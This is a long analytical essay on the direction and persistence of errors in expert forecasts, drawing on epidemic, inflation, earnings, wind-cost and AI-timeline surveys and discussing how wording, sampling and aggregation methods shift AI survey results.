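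The evidence is much weaker at the upper threshold. From December to March, only two of the zones on the list given to every expert reached 20 cases in a month, Mabalako in December and Beni in January. The 12 experts also don't provide 12 independent findings, because they all forecast the same few zones.

Munday and colleagues began collecting forecasts only when the outbreak was declining, so the effect of the threshold is hard to separate from the effect of the decline. In a decline, anyone who expects recent events to continue will overestimate the probability of further cases. The experts' additions to the list suggest that they did this. In December, the Butembo and Katwa zones each reached the two-case threshold, though only two of ten experts had named them as at risk. For January, six of eight experts named Butembo and three named Katwa, but neither reached the threshold.

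Two computer models that Munday and colleagues ran alongside the interviews showed no consistent bias in either direction. This suggests that the bias was particular to the experts, but the comparison slightly favored the models, which used data up to the start of the month, while some experts had answered up to two weeks earlier. In a shrinking outbreak, older information tends to make forecasts too high.

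### Experts and the public

Recchia and colleagues asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public the same questions in April 2020. A single survey like this can show whether two groups err in the same direction at the same time, but not whether a bias lasts. Participants gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. The table shows each group's median guess and the share of its ranges that contained the outcome.

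| Quantity by the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome or later estimate | Experts' ranges containing it | Public's ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

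The experts and the public both expected too few deaths and infections, and the public was further off. Both also overestimated the worldwide death rate among infected people. The experts slightly underestimated the British rate, while the public greatly overestimated it. The public expected far fewer infections than occurred but thought each one much more dangerous than it was, so it would be misleading to call them simply optimistic.

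Only the first row compares forecasts with a direct count. The other outcomes depend on a research team's estimate of how many infected people die, which Recchia and colleagues also used to calculate the number of infections. An error in that estimate would affect three rows.

The ranges were too narrow on every question in both groups. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four answers on average, but the experts' contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. Participants gave their best guess first, which tends to keep the range close to it, so another procedure might have produced wider ranges. The expert group was also broad, with 65 statisticians and only 19 epidemiologists. In CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, Recchia acknowledged that such people often lack the most relevant expertise.

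The US panel also underestimated deaths, despite its members' specialised experience. In early May 2020, its median forecast of deaths that year was 256,000. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus forecast 197,000, which was even further below the actual number. In the British study, 77% of self-described experts' 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the outcome, compared with 54% of other participants' ranges. For deaths, the figure was 77% in both groups.

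Experts can also be too pessimistic about an epidemic. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in which four of seven "best case" forecasts exceeded the final death toll. Judging experts only by their COVID-19 forecasts from early 2020 might therefore suggest that they are optimists by nature, which the 2014 forecasts would contradict.

A crowd that forecasts many diseases may avoid a strong bias in either direction. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, 2021) asked 562 volunteers 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months and found the combined forecasts well calibrated. The variety of diseases may have helped, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

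### Combining people with models

People and models don't always make the same errors, so several teams have combined their forecasts, most simply by averaging them. Munday and colleagues gave half the weight to the experts and half to their two models. For the zones in the main survey, adding the models improved the experts' forecasts of two or more cases, where the experts' bias was strongest. For other zones, it made the forecasts worse in every month. The experts had to name the few other zones they thought at risk, and their local knowledge may have helped them rule out the rest.

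In Germany and Poland, adding the crowd's forecasts to the hub's models improved case forecasts at every horizon from one to four weeks, but mostly made death forecasts worse. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people are relatively good at anticipating changes that are hard to put into equations, such as the effect of a lockdown. Models may be better at predicting deaths from cases already reported.

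Another method is to ask people for one input and let a model calculate the rest. In Britain, Bosse and colleagues let participants forecast the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. A model then used it to forecast cases and deaths. The case forecasts were about as good as direct ones, but the error score for deaths was about twice that of direct forecasts, probably because the model assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to cases when the ratio was changing. Participants couldn't see the implied death forecasts, so they couldn't have noticed the problem.

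*Crowdsourced Perceptions of Human Behavior to Improve Computational Forecasts of US National Incident Cases of COVID-19* reports a more encouraging result. A crowd judged how well people were following public health measures, and adding those judgements to a computer model improved its case forecasts one to three weeks ahead. The crowd supplied information about behaviour that appears in case counts only later, and the model calculated the forecasts.

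### Phase, threshold or forecaster

The direction of error in short-term forecasts of COVID-19 cases depended mainly on the phase of the outbreak. In Germany and Britain, the crowd predicted too few cases before a peak and too many after it. The error reversed within weeks, so a fixed optimism or pessimism among the participants can't explain it. Model ensembles erred in the same directions at about the same times, so the cause is also unlikely to be purely psychological. But the influenza volunteers predicted a rise too early, which shows that forecasters' expectations matter too, especially before an epidemic has taken off.

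The Ebola interviews are the best evidence that the threshold matters, but they cover a few months of one declining outbreak. Repeating them during a growing outbreak would help to show whether the threshold or the outbreak's phase better explains the errors. The threshold would be the better explanation if experts again gave too much probability to two cases and too little to twenty, whereas probabilities that were too low for both would point to the phase.

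The choice of forecasters seems to affect the size of the error more than its direction. In 2020, experts and the public both underestimated deaths, but the experts were closer and their ranges contained the true number more often. Forecasters gave ranges that were too narrow more consistently than they erred in one direction, although the US panel's pooled ranges are a partial exception.

A correction based on the epidemic's phase would be hard to use, because nobody knows at the time that a peak has passed. An upward correction that suited the growth phase would increase the overshoot after the peak.

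## What longer records show in economics and energy

An epidemic wave lasts a few months, so a study of one wave can't show whether a panel's bias will return in the next one. Some economic surveys have run for decades and cover several periods of rising and falling inflation.

### Inflation forecasts since the 1970s

The Survey of Professional Forecasters at first asked about a broad index of prices across the US economy, and it added consumer prices in 1981. Its inflation forecasts were generally too low in the 1970s and generally too high in the early 1980s, when inflation fell faster than the panelists expected. An analyst who raised the panel's forecasts in 1980 to correct for the previous decade's errors would have made the forecasts for the following years worse.

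Something similar happened after the pandemic. *Deep-π* (2026), a paper that uses a neural network to estimate the trend in US inflation, scores the panel's median forecasts of average consumer price inflation over the next twelve months. The table compares these forecasts with those from an autoregression, a statistical model that predicts inflation from its own recent values. Errors are in percentage points, and the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

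| Surveys | Panel's average error | Panel's typical error | Autoregression's average error | Autoregression's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation rising (six surveys, early 2021 to spring 2022) | −3.9 | 4.3 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Inflation falling (six surveys, summer 2022 to late 2023) | +0.2 | 0.5 | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| All twelve | −1.8 | 3.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 |

In early 2021, the panel expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, but actual inflation was 7.3%. From the summer of 2022, its forecasts were close to the outcome. Adding 3.9 points to those later forecasts to offset the earlier errors would have made them more than 4 points too high.

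Like the COVID-19 case forecasters, the autoregression was too low before the peak and too high after it. Its average error over the three years was close to zero because the two errors cancelled out. The panel didn't overshoot after the peak. Its members seem to have expected inflation to return to normal fairly soon, which was wrong in 2021 and right in late 2022.

The panel's average error over all twelve surveys was about 2.5 standard errors from zero, calculated as if the surveys were independent. They weren't, because consecutive surveys forecast overlapping twelve-month periods and all the large errors came from one surge in inflation.

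Other forecasters also missed the surge. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts for 2021, when US inflation averaged 6.9%. Forecasts for the year averaged 3.9% across the panel's four surveys, 3.4% in the Blue Chip survey of economists, and 2.7% from the Congressional Budget Office. Comparing the panel with other experts would therefore have given little warning that its forecasts were far too low.

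Stevanović blames the long period of stable inflation that began in the mid-1980s, which dominated both the data used by statistical models and the experience of younger people. He used a simple model's errors from 1978–79, when inflation was also rising, to correct its forecast for 2021. This raised the forecast from about 3.5% to 6.8%, almost exactly the actual rate. He argues that a forecaster could have recognised the similarity in December 2020, when supply chains were under severe strain and commodity prices were rising. But he chose the comparison after the outcome was known. A forecaster who had compared 2021 with the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when inflation stayed low, would have had no reason to raise the forecast.

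The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey of professional forecasters since 1999. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* cites a 2025 finding that the ECB's own inflation forecasts erred toward its target. They were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. The Bank of Korea's forecasts followed the same pattern, and their errors kept the same sign for long periods.

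Outside forecasters may have the same habit. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a 2024 review found that the Bank of England's errors were barely distinguishable from those of outside forecasters, possibly because both assumed interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected.

We would expect these errors from forecasters who think inflation will return to its target sooner than it does. The errors suggest raising forecasts when inflation is above target and lowering them when it is below, but this rule would have done badly with the US panel. In December 2020, inflation was 1.3%, below the US target of 2%, so the rule would have lowered forecasts just before inflation surged. In August 2022, annual inflation was still close to 8%, so the rule would have raised forecasts that needed almost no adjustment.

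Expertise seems to have improved the panel's forecasts without making them much less biased. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares the panel's one-year inflation forecasts with those of US households in the Michigan Survey of Consumers. The two sets of forecasts were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were better at distinguishing periods of high inflation from those of low inflation.

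### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Panelists in the Philadelphia survey make probability forecasts of growth and inflation by dividing 100% among ranges such as 1–2% and 2–3%. Campbell and Moore studied 16,559 of the survey's forecasts made since 1968 to test whether forecasters are as accurate as they think they are. The Irish Times' *professional forecasters cant forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. Even when they were 100% confident, they were right only about two-thirds of the time.

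Campbell and Moore found little evidence of optimism, according to a summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). We would expect this if overprecision lasted while directional errors came and went. But long periods of optimism and pessimism can also cancel out in an average over more than fifty years.

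A different test gives more mixed results. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York divides each squared forecast error by the variance of the forecaster's stated probabilities. The ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. In surveys from 1982 to 2022, it averaged between two and four for forecasts one to two years ahead. A ratio of four means the errors were about twice as large as the stated uncertainty implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so forecasters were less sure than they should have been.

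The evidence of long-range overconfidence is stronger for economic growth than for inflation. The ratio for growth was clearly above one for forecasts seven and eight quarters ahead, while the 90% intervals around the inflation estimates included one at every lead time. The overall pattern remained when Del Negro left out the pandemic, but the degree of long-range overconfidence depended on the years included. A high ratio doesn't prove that overprecision is the only fault, because squared errors include the squared bias, so a directional bias would also raise the ratio.

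The two studies disagree about short-range forecasts partly because they measure different things. If a forecaster is confident that inflation will be between 2% and 3% and it turns out to be 3.1%, the forecast was wrong, but the squared error may be small. A forecaster who often misses narrowly can therefore have a poor hit rate but still have a low ratio of squared error to variance.

Overprecision in this survey looks more persistent than directional bias, at least for growth forecasts more than a year ahead. Correcting it would require different adjustments at different lead times. Widening every range by the same amount would improve the long-term forecasts but worsen the short-term ones, whose ranges may already be too wide.

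Overprecision and bias may have related causes. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) argue in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* that forecasters give too much weight to information that only they have.

### Why earnings analysts changed direction

Stock market analysts forecast earnings for thousands of companies and learn within a year whether they were right. Guedj and Bouchaud (2018), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, studied annual earnings per share from 1987 to 2004 for 1,663 US companies and more than 1,100 in Europe and Japan.

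The analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked. Their forecasts were about 60% too high a year before a company announced its earnings and about 10% too high a month before. Eleven months ahead, repeating the previous year's earnings was about as accurate as the analysts' forecasts and much less biased. The optimism was strong in the early 1990s, almost disappeared in 1993–95 and grew again during the internet bubble. By 2003 it was small again for forecasts three months ahead, but not for those six months ahead.

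Analysts get regular feedback, so ignorance of their past errors is unlikely to explain why the bias kept returning. Guedj and Bouchaud suggest that incentives may be the cause. Many analysts work for institutions that profit when share prices rise, and they may find it easier to publish good news than bad. Companies may also give them overly favourable information. The bias was smaller for larger companies, perhaps because more investors would notice a bad forecast. It may also have shrunk before each announcement because an unrealistic forecast is harder to defend when the true figure is about to come out.

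Analysts' forecasts were also much closer to each other than to the outcome, with errors typically three to ten times as large as the differences between forecasts. Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that analysts copy each other. This is plausible, but analysts working independently from the same incomplete information could also agree closely and all be wrong.

Later forecasts erred in the opposite direction. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018) examined quarterly earnings from 2010 to 2016 for companies in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, two US share indexes. Earnings fell short of the average forecast in only about 30% of reports for the S&P 500 and 28% for the Nasdaq-100. The paper cites earlier studies which found that forecasts gradually shifted from slight optimism to strong pessimism over several decades.

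Incentives could explain pessimism too. Managers dislike announcing earnings below the forecast, so they have reason to encourage forecasts they can beat, and analysts who want to stay on good terms with them have reason to go along. If the bias comes from incentives, it can last for years despite feedback and then reverse when the incentives change.

The two studies aren't directly comparable, and some of the difference in their results may come from their methods. Ban and Mansour used each analyst's last forecast before a quarterly announcement, whereas the strongest optimism in the earlier study was in annual forecasts made many months ahead. Ban and Mansour also chose companies that were in the indexes in 2016 and looked at their earnings since 2010. Companies often join an index after doing unexpectedly well, which would make past forecasts for them look too low.

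Ban and Mansour also tested whether they could remove the bias. For each analyst and company, they averaged the analyst's past signed errors and subtracted this average from the next forecast. For example, if an analyst's previous forecasts for a company were 4, 2 and 3 cents too low, the correction would raise the next forecast by 3 cents. The test was fair because they applied the correction only to forecasts made after the errors used to calculate it.

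The correction reduced the error of the average forecast by about 15% for the typical S&P 500 report and 22% for the typical Nasdaq-100 report. Giving more weight to analysts with better expected accuracy, without correcting for bias, reduced the error by only 3% and 5%. The two methods together reduced it by 21% and 28%. When Ban and Mansour used one correction for all analysts in the combined method, instead of individual ones, the reductions fell to about 15% and 20%.

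This is much better evidence for a correction than the inflation record provides. The bias was stable enough from quarter to quarter for past errors to help correct new forecasts, and the test covered more than 10,000 earnings reports. But all seven years fell within one long US expansion. The results don't show how the correction would perform in a recession, when earnings can suddenly fall and a correction that raises forecasts would add to the error.

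### Wind power costs fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of technology costs take much longer to resolve. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) collected forecasts of the levelised cost of wind power from 163 wind energy experts. This is roughly the cost of building and running a wind farm over its lifetime, divided by the electricity it produces. The median forecasts were for costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. The experts saw a 10% chance of reductions of more than 40% by 2030.

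Wind energy costs fell much faster than the experts had forecast. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared the forecasts with published estimates of actual costs from 2014 to 2019. Onshore costs had fallen by 28–36% and offshore costs by 28–49%. In five years, they had fallen about as much as the experts had expected in fifteen, or more. They had fallen even further than in the median expert's low-cost scenario, which was supposed to leave only a 10% chance that actual costs would be lower.

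Part of the difference arose because the organisers had asked the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, both of which fell. For onshore wind, adjusting for these changes narrows the gap by only about 5% of the cost. The experts may also have underestimated how much auctions would force developers to compete on price.

Turbines also grew faster than expected. In 2015, the experts predicted that the typical offshore turbine in Europe would grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 megawatts in 2030. By 2019, it had reached 7 megawatts, so almost half the expected growth had happened in less than a third of the time.

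The more accurate experts gave lower cost estimates and wider ranges between their median and low-cost scenarios. But after an unexpectedly large fall in costs, the most optimistic experts will look most accurate whether they had better judgement or simply expected every technology to become cheap. A second period in which costs fell slowly would help distinguish these explanations.

Learning curves, a standard alternative to asking experts, assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total installed capacity doubles. With a learning rate of 10%, for example, two doublings would reduce costs by 19%. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore wind costs fell by 35–46% for each doubling, two to four times the long-term rate. A learning curve fitted to earlier data would therefore have underestimated the fall by about as much as the experts did.

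For offshore wind, a learning curve would have been less accurate than the experts. Some studies show that costs rose substantially between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have predicted further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling, although they underestimated how fast.

Models based on past cost trends seem to have forecast energy costs more accurately than experts, according to a comparison by Meng and colleagues (2021) cited in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for six technologies with actual costs in 2019 and found that both the experts and the models had underestimated progress in almost all of them. A model can therefore be more accurate than experts and still share their bias, because past trends don't reflect a new policy or a sudden growth in demand, and experts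 may overlook these too.

The direction of the error differs between energy technologies. *Clean technology cost projections* says that many published projections are still too high, especially for solar panels and batteries. Nuclear cost forecasts have often been too low, and reactors in the United States and western Europe have repeatedly cost far more than planned. An analyst who lowered every energy cost forecast because wind and solar forecasts had been too high would have made the forecasts for these reactors worse.

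It may help to ask experts about things they can judge more reliably than future costs. According to the geothermal paper, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customised for each project, then used the ratings to estimate how quickly costs would fall with experience. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap with outcomes more easily, and all three technologies had already become much cheaper.

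In 2020, Wiser and colleagues repeated the wind survey with 140 experts. The 2015 survey had offered a default figure for current costs, and experts may have stayed too close to it, so this time each expert estimated 2019 costs before forecasting costs in 2025, 2035 and 2050. The median forecasts were that costs would fall by 17–35% by 2035 and 37–49% by 2050. The forecast costs for 2050 were about half those forecast in 2015, mainly because costs had already fallen so far.

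The two surveys contain many answers but provide only one test of the experts' forecasts, the fall in wind costs after 2014. Onshore and offshore costs are not fully independent evidence, because cheap finance and competition between developers affected both. Lowering the 2020 forecasts would make them more accurate only if the experts had again underestimated how much costs would fall. The 2020 survey's forecasts for 2025 allow an early test, but they provide little evidence about whether the forecasts for 2050 are too high.

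### When panel members change

A panel's average forecast can change even if no member changes their mind. Suppose five experts forecast inflation of 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 4%, for an average of 3%. Two newcomers who forecast 2% then replace the two who forecast 4%. The average falls to 2.2%, although the three experts who stayed have not changed their forecasts.

The average can even move in the opposite direction to opinion. If the three remaining experts each raise their inflation forecasts by half a point, to 2.5%, 2.5% and 3.5%, the new average is about 2.8%. That is lower than the previous round's 3%, even though everyone who answered both times now expects higher inflation.

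Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) pointed out this problem in the Philadelphia survey. A simple remedy is to compare only the experts who answered in both rounds, which in the example shows a rise of half a point. This measures how those experts changed their forecasts, but not what the people who left would have said. If experts tend to leave after bad forecasts, for example, those who remain may not represent the original panel.

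Changes in membership matter most when experts have lasting differences. Del Negro found that in the Philadelphia survey, stated uncertainty varied more between panelists than the panel's average varied over time. The standard deviation of a panelist's growth forecast was below one percentage point for the most confident and often above two for the least confident. Forecasters who were confident in one survey tended to be confident in the next. If several confident members left, the panel could appear to have become less certain about the economy.

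Past experience may create similar differences in the forecasts themselves. In household survey data that Stevanović examined, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4% over the next year in February 2021, compared with 3% among those under 40. He suggests that older people remembered the high inflation of the 1970s. If professional forecasters differ in the same way, a panel could lose the benefit of that memory as its older members retire. But even before 2020, older people usually expected about half a percentage point more inflation than younger people, so their better forecasts in 2021 may partly reflect a habit of expecting higher inflation, which would be less useful when inflation is low.

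A correction based on a panel's past errors may therefore become less useful when the panel's members change. Correcting each expert separately avoids part of this problem, because an expert's correction is dropped when that expert leaves. But newcomers have no record from which to estimate a correction. Ban and Mansour left out forecasts by analysts with no previous forecasts for the company, so their results don't show how to correct a newcomer.

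## How question wording and sampling shift AI surveys

Most of the events in AI surveys haven't happened yet, so nobody can measure the errors as Ban and Mansour did for stock market analysts. But some errors can still be detected by comparing answers. If two random halves of a large sample get different wordings of the same question, and their typical answers are 40 years apart, at least one of those answers must be wrong by 20 years or more.

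### New samples and a standing panel

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, it wrote to people who had published at leading venues, so the respondents changed. The questions stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the sampling changed. The 738 respondents in 2022 had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, which it reports as a 15% response rate.

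According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to get a representative sample by paying respondents $50 and sending many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning risk might have attracted people with strong opinions about it.

The fourth survey used the same six venues, and its results did not come out until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, about 10%. It then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents, whom it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

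The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. Its organisers wanted the specialists policymakers were most likely to consult, so they drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues report that 280 (7%) of the 4,013 people on these lists completed at least one of the first three surveys. The share was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for company staff. Invitees could also recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations.

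LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and offers prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 15 minutes for AI Impacts' questionnaire.

Organisers of a standing panel can see whether individuals change their minds, which they can't do with a new sample, but members can leave. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. Those who stay can compare their forecasts with other people's and will later learn how accurate they were, so over time they may become less like the specialists who never joined.

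### A year or a probability

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. A random half of respondents estimate the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. People with a settled view should give matching answers either way.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. The table shows the median answers for HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) and for "full automation of labour", which applies the same standard to every occupation.

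| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two question wordings. Those asked for the date when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% typically put it 20 years away. Those asked for a probability typically gave only a 30% chance within 20 years, and their median reached 50% at 40 years. Because random assignment should have made the two groups' opinions much the same, the wording itself roughly doubled the expected wait.

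The effect also appears for individual jobs. Respondents asked for a probability typically gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% said 2043 or earlier.

The set years of 10, 20 and 40 may work as hints, since respondents may take them as the normal range and spread their probabilities accordingly. Asking people to name a year for a 10% chance may distort answers too, because they have to pick one even if they consider the whole idea remote. The survey can't show which version is closer to what researchers believe, and many may have had no definite belief before AI Impacts asked.

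The published 2023 median for HLMI, which combines both groups, is 2047. That is 24 years after the survey, between the 20 and 40 years in the raw answers. Averaging the groups keeps the rounds comparable as long as the mix stays the same. It would remove the bias only if the two wordings erred by about the same amount in opposite directions, which nobody can check yet.

### Tasks or occupations

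An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at least soon after. But the published 2023 medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Portfolio gives the 2024 medians as 2042 and 2098, still a gap of 56 years.

If both milestones arrived in 2080, the 2023 respondents would have been 33 years too early on HLMI and 36 years too late on full automation. Someone could then cite the same survey to show that AI researchers expect progress too soon or that they expect it too late. People mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

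The gap is hard to explain because the questions differ in several ways. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines could do particular jobs, which may remind them how hard some jobs would be to automate. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, but someone picturing a whole job may still think of customers and employers who would resist the change. AI Impacts could learn more by changing one of these features at a time.

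Adamczewski proposes giving both questions equal weight in a single headline result. Combined with his other changes to the analysis, this gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single result makes it harder to quote only the convenient half of the survey. But 2073 isn't obviously a better forecast, and someone who thinks one of the questions confused respondents should discard it instead of giving it half the weight. Publishing the dates from both questions together seems safer.

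### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. It then averages the curves year by year (a linear pool with equal weights) and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. The curves are necessary because one group gave probabilities for fixed years and the other gave years for fixed probabilities.

The curves are gamma distributions, which have two parameters, so each curve can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually misses the third. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared differences in probability. This method treats the step from 90% to 95% like the step from 50% to 55%, although the first halves the remaining doubt and the second cuts it by only a tenth. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but the fitted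 curve put the chance at 99.98%, or several thousand to 1.

Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. These fits misrepresent some individuals, but they are no reason to distrust the 2047 date, because the combined forecast hardly changed when he refitted the data with curves that pass through all three answers.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. For full automation, the average probability reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in about 2110, but it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A minority of respondents thought full automation had little chance of happening for centuries, and their curves lower the average. Taking the median probability for each year instead gives later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

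Averaging the years would be far worse. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. Analysts can test these choices on the existing answers and publish the range of results, but they can't find out afterwards how people would have answered a different question.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average prediction was 28% for the slow scenario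 and 23% for the rapid one. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' report presented the 23% as the chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario would give the same answer, 30%, as an expert who is 99% sure.

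Suppose p is the probability that the rapid scenario turns out to be the best match. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose it in that case, and b the share who would choose it otherwise. Then

expected share = a × p + b × (1 − p)

The expected share equals p if the panel would always agree on the right answer, so that a is 100% and b is zero. If instead a is 90% and b is 15%, an expected share of 23% implies a probability of about 11%. If a is 60% and b is 5%, the same share implies about 33%. The experts gave only the share, so reweighting or averaging their answers cannot recover the probability.

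Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied to Bouchard that the format lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts on a question that has no official answer. Murphy at first also defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the report added that they concerned the best match. But by early December 2025, the institute had revised the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another critic, who writes as titotal, with persuading the institute.

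The revision made the description accurate, but it didn't settle Bouchard's other objection. The slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress, and the experts had no option below it. They may have treated it as the least that could happen and raised their expectations. Murphy answered that "best match" also covers slower progress and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. The institute could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of the panel a lowest scenario in which AI barely improves.

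Background information may have affected another LEAP forecast. Experts saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours before they forecast the share for 2030. A new version of the paper behind that estimate gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, which is nine times the estimate the experts saw but about four times the new one. If they had seen 4.1% instead, experts who expected a ninefold rise would have answered 37%, while those who had a particular level in mind would still have answered 18%. The organisers can disclose the problem, but they would have to ask the question again to measure its effect.

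### Who answers

A low response rate leaves plenty of room for bias, though it doesn't prove that a survey is biased. Suppose 15% of invitees answer and half of them expect a milestone by 2050. The true share among all invitees could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents expect it, to 92.5%, if all of them do. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the answers alone can't rule them out.

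Bias from people who stop partway through is much easier to bound. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculated that the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster would still have been 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the questions about it had been among the least worried. This calculation doesn't cover the 85% who never answered a question.

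To test whether worried researchers were more likely to take part, AI Impacts looked at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that a committed minority isn't responsible for the result. It is weaker evidence about people who refuse to take part because they dislike the subject, since they would be missing from this group too. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research.

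Known differences in who responds shift the results in both directions. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample might have given an earlier date. But Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to the 2016 survey had less experience and fewer citations, and that such researchers were more optimistic about when HLMI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

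Self-selection can be much stronger when people choose to attend an event on the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The audience also saw slightly different wording, chose from ranges and answered more than two years later, so self-selection probably accounts for only part of the difference.

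LEAP's organisers know more about the people who didn't answer, because they recorded characteristics of everyone on their initial lists. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst adjusts the weights until respondents match the invitees on one characteristic, does the same for the next, and repeats this until they roughly match on all of them. If lab employment were the only characteristic, each lab employee would count 2.25 times (18/8) and everyone else about 0.9 times (82/92). After raking on age, experience and other characteristics too, lab staff made up 16% of the weighted sample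 and people with ties to Effective Altruism 12%, but the main results barely changed.

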